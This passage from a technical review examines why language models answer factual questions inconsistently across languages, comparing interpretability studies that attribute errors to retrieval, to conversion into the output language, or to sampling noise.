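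Of these studies, Bandarkar and colleagues separate failed retrieval from missing knowledge most clearly. A correct answer in one language usually means that the model has stored the fact, but not necessarily in a form it can use in every language. The model may also have stored a fact that it gets wrong in all the tested languages.

In another experiment, they asked 250 questions in 11 English wordings each. Qwen gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 125 of them, nearly as many as the 139 on which it did so across 31 languages. For GLM, the figures were 76 and 158. Recall of obscure facts can therefore be fragile within a single language, so some of the inconsistency across languages may not be caused by language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) takes advantage of the variation by exploring a question through several languages, which improved performance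 in every model tested. This suggests that models get some questions wrong even though they can retrieve the fact in another way.

### Do larger models leave the shared space?

If retrieval relies on representations that languages share, questions in a language whose representations drift from the shared ones should benefit less from facts learned in other languages. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) argue in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* that this happens, and that larger models drift further. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion.

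All their questions were multiple-choice, and the models answered with a letter. Inconsistent answers therefore can't come from a failure to write the answer in the right language. At every fourth layer, Lim and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the answer options written out in full, once in the language of the question and once in English. They then took the logarithm of the ratio:

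log [p(options in the question's language) ÷ p(options in English)]

A positive value means that the hidden state is closer to the wording in the question's language than to the English wording. In the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen model, hidden states in the middle layers were closer to the English wording. In the largest Gemma model, they were closer to the wording in the question's language from layer 22, and the two larger Qwen models showed a similar tendency. A plot of the hidden states for 50 questions was consistent with this. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the languages mostly overlapped in layers 18 to 38. In the largest Gemma model, they overlapped only partly, in layers 14 to 26, before separating into clusters.

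Within most models, the languages that drifted furthest from English tended to have lower accuracy. On a set of exam questions translated into 15 languages, the correlation between drift and accuracy was −0.6 in the smallest Qwen model, −0.7 in the middle one and −0.5 in the largest, though the last was not statistically significant. On a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation between drift and consistency weakened from −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model to zero in the largest. The link is therefore weakest in the largest Qwen model, which should show the drift most clearly. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in different languages.

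They also tested the idea with steering vectors that push each language's hidden states towards those of English. Adding the vectors improved accuracy and consistency with English in the smallest Gemma model, while steering in the opposite direction reduced both. Larger models benefited less. In the largest Qwen model, the vectors may have improved consistency but reduced accuracy on two of the three tests.

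The tests provide only indirect evidence about factual recall. The prompt lists the answer options in the question's language, so the lens may rank those words higher because the model has just read them. The reading test supplies a passage containing the answer, so the model doesn't have to retrieve a stored fact. Lim and colleagues also did not limit their analysis to questions the model answers correctly in English, so missing knowledge could explain some of the errors.

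If large models store some knowledge separately by language, failed retrieval is harder to distinguish from missing knowledge, because a model could have a fact stored for one language but not for another.

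## Do answers go wrong when they are put into the output language?

A model may retrieve the right object and still fail to put it into the language of the question. The clearest sign is an answer such as "London" to a question in Spanish, where the city is called "Londres". *LinguaMap* treats this failure as a separate problem from a wrong answer in the right language, such as 多伦多 (Toronto) when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada.

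"Toronto" is harder to explain as a conversion error, because even a bad translation of "Ottawa" should refer to Ottawa. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, for example, a model correctly placed Hebrew in the Afro-Asiatic language family when prompted in English. Asked to translate that answer into Chinese, it got only the wording wrong, writing the word-for-word rendering 非洲-亚洲语族 instead of the standard 亚非语系.

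Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that answers go wrong mainly in the late layers, when the model switches to the output language. Their evidence is the depth at which the wrong answer first ranks highest.

### When the wrong answer takes the lead

Wang and colleagues tracked the correct answer's logit-lens rank across layers, in both the question's language and English. When the models answered correctly, both ranks were poor in the early layers and began to improve sharply at about layer 12 of 32 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 of 24 in BLOOM. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the start of object extraction. At layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM, the English answer's rank began to worsen while the rank of the answer in the question's language kept improving, which they interpret as the start of conversion. Their similarity curves drop at the same layers.

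The curves for errors look much the same until late in the network. The correct answer still rises in the middle layers in both languages, but the wrong answer overtakes it in the last layers. For example, when LLaMA2 is asked in Chinese about the capital of West Germany, the correct answer, Bonn, leads in English in the middle-to-upper layers, but a wrong Chinese answer passes the correct Chinese one near the end. A Spanish question about the capital of the Kingdom of the Netherlands shows the same pattern.

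Because these are errors, the wrong answer must end up ahead of the right one, so only the depth at which it overtakes is informative. Even the depth is ambiguous, because the curve follows the wrong answer only in the language of the question. In LLaMA2, Chinese words rise late whether they are right or wrong. If the model had retrieved the wrong answer "Berlin" in the middle layers and then translated it perfectly, the Chinese name for Berlin would still have appeared only near the end. A curve for the wrong answer in English would distinguish this case from a failed conversion, but Wang and colleagues don't plot one.

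The individual examples are stronger evidence than the averages, because "Berlin" cannot have ranked first at a layer where "Bonn" did, but it could have been a close second. All 11 examples that Wang and colleagues plot are questions about capitals, and several of the subjects have an obvious alternative city: Berlin for West Germany, The Hague for the Netherlands, Paris for Vichy France. If the final token's hidden state contains both cities, the competition between them may have begun during retrieval and been resolved in the last layers.

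### A shortcut past the last layers

If the last layers introduce the error, bypassing them should help. The hidden state before those layers is not yet in its final form, so Wang and colleagues replace the layers with a linear map from the state after layer n to the state after the last layer, N:

f(h(n)) = β · W · h(n) + b ≈ h(N)

The matrix W describes how a small change in h(n) alters h(N). It is the same kind of matrix as in the Jacobian lens, but averaged over questions that the model answers correctly in one language. The vector b is the average of what W leaves unexplained. W tends to underestimate the size of the change, so a factor β scales it up. Each language has one map for all relations, fitted on 25 correctly answered facts per relation. The map worked best from layer 30 in LLaMA2 and layer 21 in BLOOM, so it replaces only the last two or three layers.

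The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 12 languages for LLaMA2 and seven for BLOOM, with English also listed separately.

| Method | LLaMA2, average | LLaMA2, English | BLOOM, average | BLOOM, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.47 | 81.41 | 43.24 | 46.81 |
| Linear shortcut | 76.08 | 85.06 | 51.67 | 58.24 |
| Question translated into English, answer translated back | 53.88 | 81.41 | 28.03 | 46.81 |
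| Top token of a late layer, translated | 13.93 | 43.05 | 15.68 | 26.85 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.26 | 80.43 | 31.73 | 49.97 |

The shortcut improved accuracy in every language, and cross-lingual consistency rose from 70.4% to 75.5% in LLaMA2 and from 54.2% to 60.3% in BLOOM. Machine translation of the questions and answers did much worse than the original models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to mistranslated names. Fine-tuning, which means further training on example questions, made little difference to LLaMA2 and harmed BLOOM. (For LLaMA2, the published figures for individual languages average 68.5%, which would make fine-tuning harmful there too.)

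Much of what the shortcut repairs is unlikely to be a failed change of language, because English answers improved too. LLaMA2's middle layers are already close to English, so its English answers should need little conversion, yet the shortcut raised their accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with an average of 4.7 in the other languages. In BLOOM, English gained more than any other language. The vector b, which is the same for every question in a language, may simply push the output towards well-formed answers. Tests by Gopal and colleagues showed that adding a constant can raise accuracy without supplying anything the model lacked.

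The shortcut's starting layer also fits the explanation poorly. In Wang and colleagues' curves, conversion in LLaMA2 begins at layer 28, but the shortcut starts at layer 30, so it cannot bypass a fault that arises in the first part of conversion. At most, the gain suggests that the right answer was still recoverable from the state at layer 30.

One of the baselines tests more directly whether a correct English answer is available just before the end. Wang and colleagues took the lens's top token at layer 30, translated it into the question's language and checked it against the correct answer. Only 13.93% of these answers were right, and in Japanese and Korean fewer than 0.3%. These low scores are weak evidence that the English answer is missing, because the same procedure scores only 43.05% on English questions, which need no translation, so it loses about half of the answers for other reasons.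 A single token is often just a fragment of a name, and the top token may already be in the question's language, since conversion is under way at layer 30. Wang and colleagues don't otherwise count how many errors had the correct English answer ranked first.

The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the samples used for fitting and evaluation may overlap. Each map is fitted to up to 500 facts, and Wang and colleagues report accuracy on all 2,619. The model already answered those 500 correctly, so they cannot produce the gain directly, but a map fitted to them is unlikely to make the model get them wrong. Including them in the evaluation could therefore hide damage that the map does to new questions. Overlap alone probably doesn't explain the result, because fine-tuning used the same number of examples and the same evaluation without comparable success.

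The choice of settings is a bigger concern. For each language, the researchers tried 1,092 combinations of settings (13 starting layers, 21 values of β and four sample sizes) and kept the most accurate one. They don't mention using a separate set of questions for this search. If they searched on the evaluation questions themselves, picking the best combination would inflate the gain.

### Can the model translate the answers it fails to give?

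Lu and colleagues found that the correct English answer leads in the middle layers in about a fifth of Llama-3.2-3B's errors. To test whether the model could translate these answers, they asked it for translations directly, for example of the word "mammal" into Spanish. The model translated 56.1% of the answers correctly, although it had given only 21.3% of them in response to the factual questions. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model can translate but doesn't fully use this ability during recall.

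This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the translation prompt supplies the correct answer, while a factual question requires the model to find it. A fairer comparison uses only the 792 factual questions on which the correct English answer led at layer 21. The model answered 385 of these correctly, or 48.6%, which is less than eight points below its accuracy on explicit translation. The true gap may be wider, because the two sets of words differ and the answers the model can recall are probably easier to translate. Retrieval still accounts for most of the original 35-point difference.

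An answer can also be lost after layer 21 for reasons unrelated to language. On English questions, which need no translation, the model's final answer was correct in only 81.3% of the cases where the right answer led in the middle layers.

Lu and colleagues then compared the components behind recall and translation. In both tasks, the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 27 contributed most to producing the word in the target language. In the patching tests, which covered layers 22 to 25, restoring an MLP component recovered 9.8% of the lost probability on average, compared with 2.7% for an attention component. But the activity of the neurons in these layers differed between the two tasks, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.5. Lu and colleagues infer that the model translates in a partly different and less effective way when it answers a factual question.

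That inference needs a baseline, because two factual questions about different relations might also have a similarity of 0.5. The prompts for the two tasks also differ in wording and often in language. Changing the route is a better test.

### Adding a translation signal

Lu and colleagues tried to make recall more like translation by adding a steering vector at the final token position. The vector is the average hidden state on translation prompts minus the average on factual prompts. The averages cover all the relations and languages, so the vector is not specific to any one answer or target language. On a separate set of questions, it worked best at layer 21, the earliest of the seven layers tested.

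The main measure is the rate of correct conversion, which is how often the final answer is correct when the correct English answer leads in the middle layers. Averaged over the five non-English languages, it rose from 39.56% to 67.74%. The table gives the results by language, in percent.

| Language of the question | Correct conversion, before | Correct conversion, with vector | Final answer correct, before | Final answer correct, with vector |
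|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.0 | 67.2 | 2.4 | 24.7 |
| Japanese | 34.5 | 57.9 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| Korean | 40.4 | 69.0 | 10.5 | 24.2 |
| French | 72.4 | 80.7 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Spanish | 50.5 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 41.2 |
| English | 81.3 | 75.5 | 61.3 | 58.9 |

English accuracy fell slightly, which makes this better evidence for a conversion fault than the linear shortcut. A vector that improved answers in general should have helped English too. The gain also isn't limited to answers that are spelled the same in two languages, such as "Paris". In a control analysis that starts from a conversion rate of 49.45%, the vector added 18.3 points over all cases and 16.7 points after the researchers removed identical spellings. (The baseline of 39.56% is lower because it gives each language equal weight, and Chinese starts at zero.)

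A rate of zero in Chinese suggests a problem other than poor translation. Lu and colleagues report that the lens's top token was often meaningless before the intervention, such as "WHAT", and changed to a sensible answer afterwards, such as "mammals". In Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the word for "what" normally stands where the answer would go. The Chinese prompt 加拿大的官方语言是 ("Canada's official language is") becomes a question if the next word is 什么 ("what"). A model that continues this way is writing a question instead of stating the fact, which is not a translation error. French and Spanish questions usually begin with the question word, so the problem should be rarer in those languages, and final accuracy improved least in them. Lu and colleagues don't count how many errors take this form.

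The recall vector from the same study gives another reason for doubt. If one vector repaired retrieval and the other repaired conversion, their gains should at least add up when the vectors are combined. Average accuracy in the five languages was 20.1% with neither vector, 31.5% with the translation vector and 39.4% with the recall vector, so the combination should reach about 51%, but it reached 41.2%. The two vectors seem to correct many of the same answers.

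The translation vector may also strengthen the information about which language to use. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, three interventions at a single layer, including one that used a difference between average states, put 76% to 97% of outputs into English. When a few interpretable features were changed at the same layer, only 0% to 5% of outputs were in English. An average difference can therefore carry information about the output language that is hard to find in individual features. If Lu and colleagues' vector mainly conveys that the answer should not be in English, it would help Chinese and harm English, as observed. The fault would still be in conversion, but the model would be failing to choose the right language, not lacking the ability to translate.

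### An independent measurement with single words

Conversion into the output language is easier to study on a task that doesn't require the model to recall a fact. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on translating 400 common words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs). The models were Aya-23-8B, tuned for 23 languages, and Llama-3.1-8B, tuned for eight.

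Bafna and colleagues used the logit lens to decode complete words from the middle layers, one token at a time. They counted a word as understood if any layer before the last produced a correct equivalent in any language except the source language. They then calculated how much of the total failure happened after that point:

translation loss proportion = (words correct at some earlier layer − words correct in the output) ÷ (words wrong in the output)

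Suppose a model finds an equivalent for 75 of 100 words in the middle layers but translates only 40 correctly. Of its 60 failures, 35 (58%) are words for which it had already found an equivalent.

Across all language pairs, failed translation accounted for an average of 49.6% of Aya's failures and 59.4% of Llama's. It accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of Aya's pairs and 78% of Llama's. The proportion was highest for target languages with little training text, reaching 91.1% when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi. It was only 17.5% when Aya translated from Telugu, because Aya identified the meaning of only about a quarter of the Telugu words, so few could fail at the later translation stage.

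The standard is looser for the middle layers than for the output. A word counts as understood if it appears once, at any layer and in any of 35 languages, whereas the output must be correct in one particular language. This increases the share of failures attributed to translation. Still, more than 91% of each model's correct outputs had appeared earlier in another language, so answers do seem to commonly appear in another language first.

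English made up only 30.7% of the correct middle-layer words in Aya and 48.5% in Llama. Most of the rest were in other languages with plenty of training text. If the same is true of factual questions, counting only English answers, as Lu and colleagues did, will miss some cases in which the model has retrieved the right object.

However, the two steps were not fully separate, because the intended output language also affected the earlier one. With Spanish words, Aya's accuracy in the middle layers was 32.9 points lower when that language was Amharic than when it was English. This would be expected if information about the language arrives before the object.

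These results show that conversion can be a serious bottleneck, but not how often it causes factual errors. Bafna and colleagues limit their claims to word translation. Their prompts contain the concept, so the model has nothing to retrieve, and translation accounts for a larger share of the failures than it would in factual recall. Many of the failures may also come from missing vocabulary. A model that has never learned the Marathi word for something cannot produce it, whereas Llama-3.2-3B could translate many of its missing answers on request.

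The problem may be smaller in larger models. On four language pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama correctly represented the meaning of about as many words in its middle layers as the 8-billion-parameter version, but translated more of them correctly. The proportion was lower in the larger model but still high.

### "London" or "Londres"

Comparing a model's layers before and after training can reveal something about where a fault lies. Von Rad and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B, which learned mainly from English text, and the more multilingual Qwen-2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For each fact, the model produced eight sets of 12 answers, with one answer per language in each set. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong option earned nothing, and an answer not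 among the options lost half a point. A set with all 12 answers correct earned an extra point.

In one Spanish example from OLMo, "London" ranked high in the later layers before training, but "Londres" never rose far enough to replace it. After training, "Londres" began to rise in the early layers and overtook "London" in the later ones. A Chinese example changed similarly. Von Rad and colleagues interpret this as a stronger connection between shared knowledge and the output language, in line with Wang and colleagues' account.

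"Londres" starts to rise long before conversion, which is odd if training repaired the output stage. The lens is also unreliable at that depth, and the two examples are not typical of what training changed. In a wider review of OLMo's errors, von Rad and colleagues found that the most common failure was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, a mixture of languages or, again, the word "what". Most of the improvement came from reducing these answers.

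The remaining errors varied with the script. In languages with a Latin script, the original model often gave the right answer in English, which is the clearest kind of conversion failure. In most languages with other scripts, it more often gave a wrong fact in the right language. Training created nearly as many new cases of right answers in English as it removed. Many of these new errors involved proper names, possibly because the training answers came from Wikidata, a public database where names often keep their English form in other languages.

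Some of the errors in Lu and colleagues' data are also probably correct answers left in English. At layer 27, which is the last layer if their numbering starts at 0, the top token matched the correct English answer in 813 of the 1,877 errors. Any token that occurs within the English answer counts as a match, so 813 is not a reliable count of such answers.

On KLAR, which requires the model to write the answer instead of choosing it, reinforcement learning raised OLMo's average accuracy from 24.6% to 33.0% in seven of the training languages and from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten other languages. Ordinary supervised training on the same facts barely changed either figure. Accuracy in English rose by 10.9 points, more than the average of 8.0 in the other six training languages. As with the linear shortcut, much of the benefit was not specific to answers that need conversion into the output language.

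### Where the language-specific neurons are

Von Rad and colleagues also looked for changes in the MLP neurons that respond mainly to one language. They measured how often each neuron was active on parallel texts in the 12 languages, scaled the 12 frequencies so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) · log p(k)

Here p(k) is the neuron's scaled frequency for language k. The entropy is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one language, and log 12, or about 2.48, for one that is equally active in all 12. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as language-specific, and each belonged to the language in which it was most active.

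After reinforcement learning, language-specific neurons tended to be in later layers of OLMo. At the depth where the difference was greatest, their cumulative share was 8.9 percentage points lower than in the original model. After supervised training, the largest difference was only 0.5 points. The shift after reinforcement learning could mean that the languages share computation through more layers before they diverge. But neurons for Latin-script languages moved earlier, while those for languages such as Arabic and Japanese became more concentrated in the last layers. The number of neurons assigned to English also rose by 38%, from 1,671 to 2,310, while the numbers for most other languages fell.

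Von Rad and colleagues warn that this evidence is correlational. They measured the neurons' activity without intervening on it, so they cannot say that the shift caused the better answers, or that the earlier layers became neutral between languages. In the original model, up to half of the attention heads that mattered most for a given language were in the first layer, but after reinforcement learning only about a fifth were. Because the training changed how the model handles language from the first layer onwards, the improvement does not show that the original fault was in the last layers.

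## Why do the studies disagree about which stage fails most?

Wang and colleagues trace most inconsistent answers to conversion, Lu and colleagues attribute nearly four fifths of errors to retrieval, and Liu and colleagues point to entity alignment. The three groups tested different models and counted different errors.

| | Wang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
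| Models | LLaMA2 7B, BLOOM 560M | Llama-3.2-3B | 12 models, 1B to 13B |
| Languages | 12 and 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | None | None | Three |
| Correct if | The full answer is right | The next token is right | The output contains the full answer |
| Errors counted | Right in English, wrong elsewhere | All wrong answers outside English | Not right in both languages |

Wang and colleagues' rule excludes most missing knowledge, while the other two rules include it.

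Only Lu and colleagues divide the errors between stages. Wang and colleagues infer the stage from the layer at which the wrong answer overtakes the right one, without counting how many errors follow that pattern. Liu and colleagues argue that models rarely answer consistently unless they can translate the names involved. Their argument makes alignment a requirement but does not show that it often fails. Llama-3.2-3B, the model Lu and colleagues studied, nearly always met the requirement. At most 6,000 of its 169,000 inconsistent cases (about 4%) involved a fact for which it could translate neither name in either direction.

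The categories also overlap. Liu and colleagues use "alignment" for both turning the subject's name into a shared representation and turning the object back into words, and the second step is the same as conversion. If a model retrieves Ottawa but cannot write 渥太华, Wang and colleagues would call it a failed language transition, while Liu and colleagues would call it a failed object alignment.

Prompts and scoring also matter. Llama-3.2-3B answered 21% of Lu and colleagues' non-English questions correctly but averaged 65% in Liu and colleagues' tests. The two studies tested different facts, and the 65% average includes English. But the three solved examples in Liu and colleagues' prompts also show the model what kind of answer to give, so unclear prompts may cause fewer errors in their data.

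### Recounting one model's errors

In Lu and colleagues' data, the model answers about 21 of every 100 non-English questions correctly. Of the 79 it gets wrong, the correct English answer leads at layer 21 on 17 and doesn't lead at that layer on the other 62.

Many of the 62 errors may involve facts that the model cannot produce in English either. Based on the model's accuracy in English, up to 39 of the 79 errors could be of this kind, and Wang and colleagues' rule would exclude them, leaving 40. If all 17 answers lost in conversion are among those 40, conversion's share of the errors would rise from 22% to 43%. Failures before conversion would still outnumber them, 23 to 17.

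The choice of layer makes an even bigger difference. Lu and colleagues published the same counts for layers 20 to 27:

| Layer | Wrong answers with the correct English answer on top | Share of all 1,877 wrong answers | Share of the 508 right answers with the English answer on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 225 | 12% | 55% |
| 21 | 407 | 22% | 76% |
| 22 | 460 | 25% | 80% |
| 23 | 445 | 24% | 79% |
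| 24 | 436 | 23% | 76% |
| 25 | 462 | 25% | 70% |
| 26 | 957 | 51% | 55% |
| 27 | 813 | 43% | 55% |

The division is stable from layer 21 to layer 25, but at layer 26 the correct English answer leads in half of all errors. Some of these may be correct answers left in English, and others may be false matches with a fragment of the answer. Bafna and colleagues' study of word translation accepts a match at any layer before the last. By that rule, conversion would account for at least 51% of Lu and colleagues' errors, close to the 50% and 59% in the word translation study.

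Lu and colleagues' conversion rate of 39.56% gives each language equal weight. The correct English answer leads at layer 21 on 33 of every 100 questions, so this rate would give only 13 right answers, but the model gets 21 right. Weighting each question equally raises the rate to 48.6%, which gives 16 right answers. The model gets the other five right without a visible English answer at layer 21.

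Those five are weak evidence of a route that bypasses English, because English questions show nearly the same pattern. In the half of the data held out for testing, about 26% of the correct answers to English questions did not lead at layer 21, compared with about 28% in the other languages. The simplest explanation is that the lens misses about a quarter of the answers at that depth, whatever the language. If it also misses a quarter of the answers that the model later loses, the model retrieved the object on about 44 of every 100 questions, not 33, and then lost it on 23 of them. Conversion would then account for 29% of the errors.

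### Tests that remove a stage

Another way to compare the stages is to choose a task that doesn't need one of them. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether claims were true or false. The claim already contains the object, so the model doesn't have to put it into words. The 1,500 claims exist in eight languages, and half are false because they pair a subject with the wrong object.

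They subtracted the model's score for FALSE from its score for TRUE, then calculated how often a true claim scored higher than a false one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change AUROC, so a mere reluctance to say "true" in some languages cannot explain the results.

English averaged 0.870 and the other languages 0.823. To measure how much information the models had encoded but not used, Ahmad and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden states whether a claim is true.

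| | English | Other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
| Model's own answer | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Lost between the two | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Slightly more than half of the gap was present in the hidden states, and the rest arose because the model made less use of what it had encoded. Llama-3B is an instruction-tuned version of the model that Lu and colleagues studied. In Arabic, it scored 0.523, barely better than guessing, while the probe reached 0.871.

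Ahmad and colleagues then tried to recover the unused part with a method they call RoSh. At up to three layers, it moves the hidden states of another language into the position and orientation of the English ones:

h′ = (h − μ(language)) · R + μ(English)

Here μ is the average hidden state for a language and R is a rotation, fitted on 750 claims in both languages. A rotation preserves all distances, so the change neither adds nor removes information about a particular claim. The change raised the average outside English from 0.823 to 0.859 and closed 75% of the gap. When the researchers fitted R to mismatched pairs of claims, performance fell far below that of the unmodified models, so the pairs of claims need to match.

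A language gap can therefore exist even when the model doesn't need to translate the object, and part of that gap can still arise late in the computation. It is less clear how far this applies to open questions. Recognising that a claim is true is easier than producing the missing object, and a weaker representation could result from a poorly identified subject as well as a poorly retrieved fact. The probe also has an advantage over the model because it learned from labelled claims, and it outperformed the model by 0.066 even in English.

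*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) removes the recall stage by putting the evidence in the prompt. A gap of 0.078 between languages remained across five models (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.084), and it was smaller for material that the models might have memorised. A language gap can therefore occur even when the model doesn't have to recall the facts from training. But the typical error in that study was leaving out some of the required details, which can hardly happen when the answer is the name of a capital.

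### Does a successful repair show where the fault was?

Lu and colleagues treat the success of their steering vectors as support for their account of the two faults. Research on editing facts in English models gives reason for caution. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling each one. They then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single MLP block, to make the model give a false answer instead. They measured success as

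rewrite score = (P(false answer, after) − P(false answer, before)) ÷ (1 − P(false answer, before))

A layer's causal tracing effect barely predicted how well edits there worked, though it should if tracing shows where a fact is stored. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average, although many of the facts seemed to be stored elsewhere.

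Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers and that a change at one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their view, causal tracing shows which hidden states carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the output. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends the criticism to changes in attention heads that make a model more truthful. The researchers picked 24 single heads at random and searched for the best change to each. Five worked as well as the heads chosen by earlier analysis, even though a probe detected truthfulness poorly from each of the five.

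Both studies concern English, but repairs to wrong answers in other languages also succeed at many depths. Liu and colleagues put English names into the prompt, Lu and colleagues add one vector at layer 3 and another at layer 21, and Wang and colleagues bypass the last two layers. The best layer for a repair can also depend on what other changes are made. When Lu and colleagues combined their two vectors, the best layer for the translation vector moved from 21 to 25. Ahmad and colleagues choose their layers one at a time for this reason.

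If Lu and colleagues' translation vector repairs only conversion, it should correct answers that the model had already found in English and leave the others wrong. In Chinese, the English answer led at layer 21 on 17.9% of the test questions, and the model answered another 2.4% correctly without the English answer leading there. Perfect conversion would give an accuracy of 20.3%, but the vector raised it to 24.7%. In Japanese, the corresponding limit was 14.1%, and the vector reached 19.5%. The vector must therefore have corrected some answers that Lu and colleagues count as failures of retrieval. Either the lens failed to detect those answers at layer 21, or the vector does more than improve translation.

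### Is much of the disagreement just noise?

All of these accounts look for a fault at some stage. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, propose that models often favour the same answer in both languages but are less sure of it in one. They describe the probability of answer k as

P(k) = exp(α · z(k)) ÷ Σ exp(α · z(j))

where z contains the model's relative preferences, α is its confidence, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose that in English the score α · z is 2 points higher for Ottawa than for Toronto, and that no other city is in contention. The model then says Ottawa 88% of the time. If its confidence in Chinese is a quarter as high, the lead shrinks to 0.5 and it says Ottawa only 62% of the time. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer would usually correct the error. If the model instead preferred Toronto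 in Chinese, asking repeatedly would only confirm the error.

Piratla and colleagues took ten answers per question from each of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One set of questions came from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and the other consisted of multiple-choice questions that mixed languages. The differences between languages shrank as they averaged over more answers. They estimate that 90% of the questions in the first set and 95% in the second show no systematic difference between languages.

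These percentages are shares of all questions, not just the inconsistent ones. Suppose a model initially gives the same answer in both languages to 88 of 100 questions, and voting resolves 7 of the 12 disagreements. The estimate would be 95%, even though 5 of the 12 disagreements remain. Questions the model gets wrong in both languages can also count as showing no difference.

Their account also predicts that answers will agree more often when the model is confident in the original language. If it gives its favourite answer there with probability p, and its confidence in the other language is γ times as high, the probability of that answer in the other language is at least

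1 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) · ((1 − p) ÷ p)^γ)

where m is the number of possible answers. With ten possible answers and γ = 0.5, a p of 0.99 guarantees at least 0.77 in the other language, while a p of 0.60 guarantees only 0.29. Agreement did rise with confidence, but other explanations predict this too. A fact that is common in the training text should be easier to identify, retrieve and translate.

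In another test, Piratla and colleagues added translations of the question in five other languages to the prompt. The share of questions answered correctly in both languages rose from 40.2% to 45.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* also reports gains from combining several languages, and consistency improved by more than the higher accuracy would explain. Extra translations may reduce noise, but they also give the model more versions of the subject's name.

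Names do seem to matter. When Piratla and colleagues put the original names into the translated questions, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy they had lost. The model's answers could vary because it barely recognises the name, in which case noise and poor subject resolution would be the same problem. Piratla and colleagues leave the cause of the variance open and give a counterexample. Models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a place in India, in almost every language, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

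Random sampling cannot explain the errors in Lu and colleagues' study, because they took the model's most probable token as its answer. If "Ottawa" had been the most probable token in every language, the model would have been right every time. Random sampling is a more plausible explanation for reasoning models, because they generate a long text before answering and small random differences early on can change the result. But removing the randomness doesn't always help. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the year an Indian organisation was founded, its answers averaged 1991.7 under normal sampling, close to the correct 1992, but with sampling turned off it always answered 1986.

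Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, also sampled repeatedly, asking four models each question ten times at each of two levels of randomness. He compared the answers in six languages using the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two sets of answer frequencies P and Q with average M, this is

distance(P, Q) = √(½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M))

where KL(P, M) is the sum of P · log(P ÷ M) over all answers. The distance is 0 when the frequencies are identical. On average it ranged from 0.126 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 between Bulgarian and Korean. It was 0.125 for capitals but 0.405 for occupations, where several answers may be correct.

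It is hard to tell how much of this is noise without a comparison between two sets of answers in the same language. If the answer is "Ottawa" nine times out of ten in one set and seven times out of ten in the other, and "Toronto" the rest of the time, the distance is about 0.22 with base-2 logarithms, and a difference like this could easily arise by chance. Chance differences are also larger when a model is less certain, which could explain part of the contrast between capitals and occupations.

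Manev concludes that inconsistency arises at least partly from how the model selects among answers it already has. Telling Gemma 3 12B to adopt the perspective of a German, Spanish or Bulgarian speaker moved its English answers closer to its answers in that speaker's language in eight of nine comparisons. This supports the idea that the answers were available, but an instruction in the prompt can affect every later stage.

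### How far the verdicts apply to larger models

The three studies that disagree tested models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, released between 2022 and 2025. Ahmad and colleagues tested eight models with up to 70 billion parameters and found much smaller gaps in the larger ones. The two smallest, Llama-3B and Mistral-7B, had gaps of 0.116 and 0.130 and account for two thirds of the average gap across the eight models. The five models with at least 24 billion parameters had gaps between 0.006 and 0.027.

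Inconsistency between languages persists in large models. GPT-5, for example, answered only about half of Piratla and colleagues' Wikipedia questions correctly in both languages. GPT-5's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot look inside the model to find out which stage failed.

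## How do consistent answers develop over pretraining?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from finished models. Some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at known steps of training. Testing these checkpoints can show when a model starts to answer correctly in each language, and whether correct answers in two languages appear at the same time.

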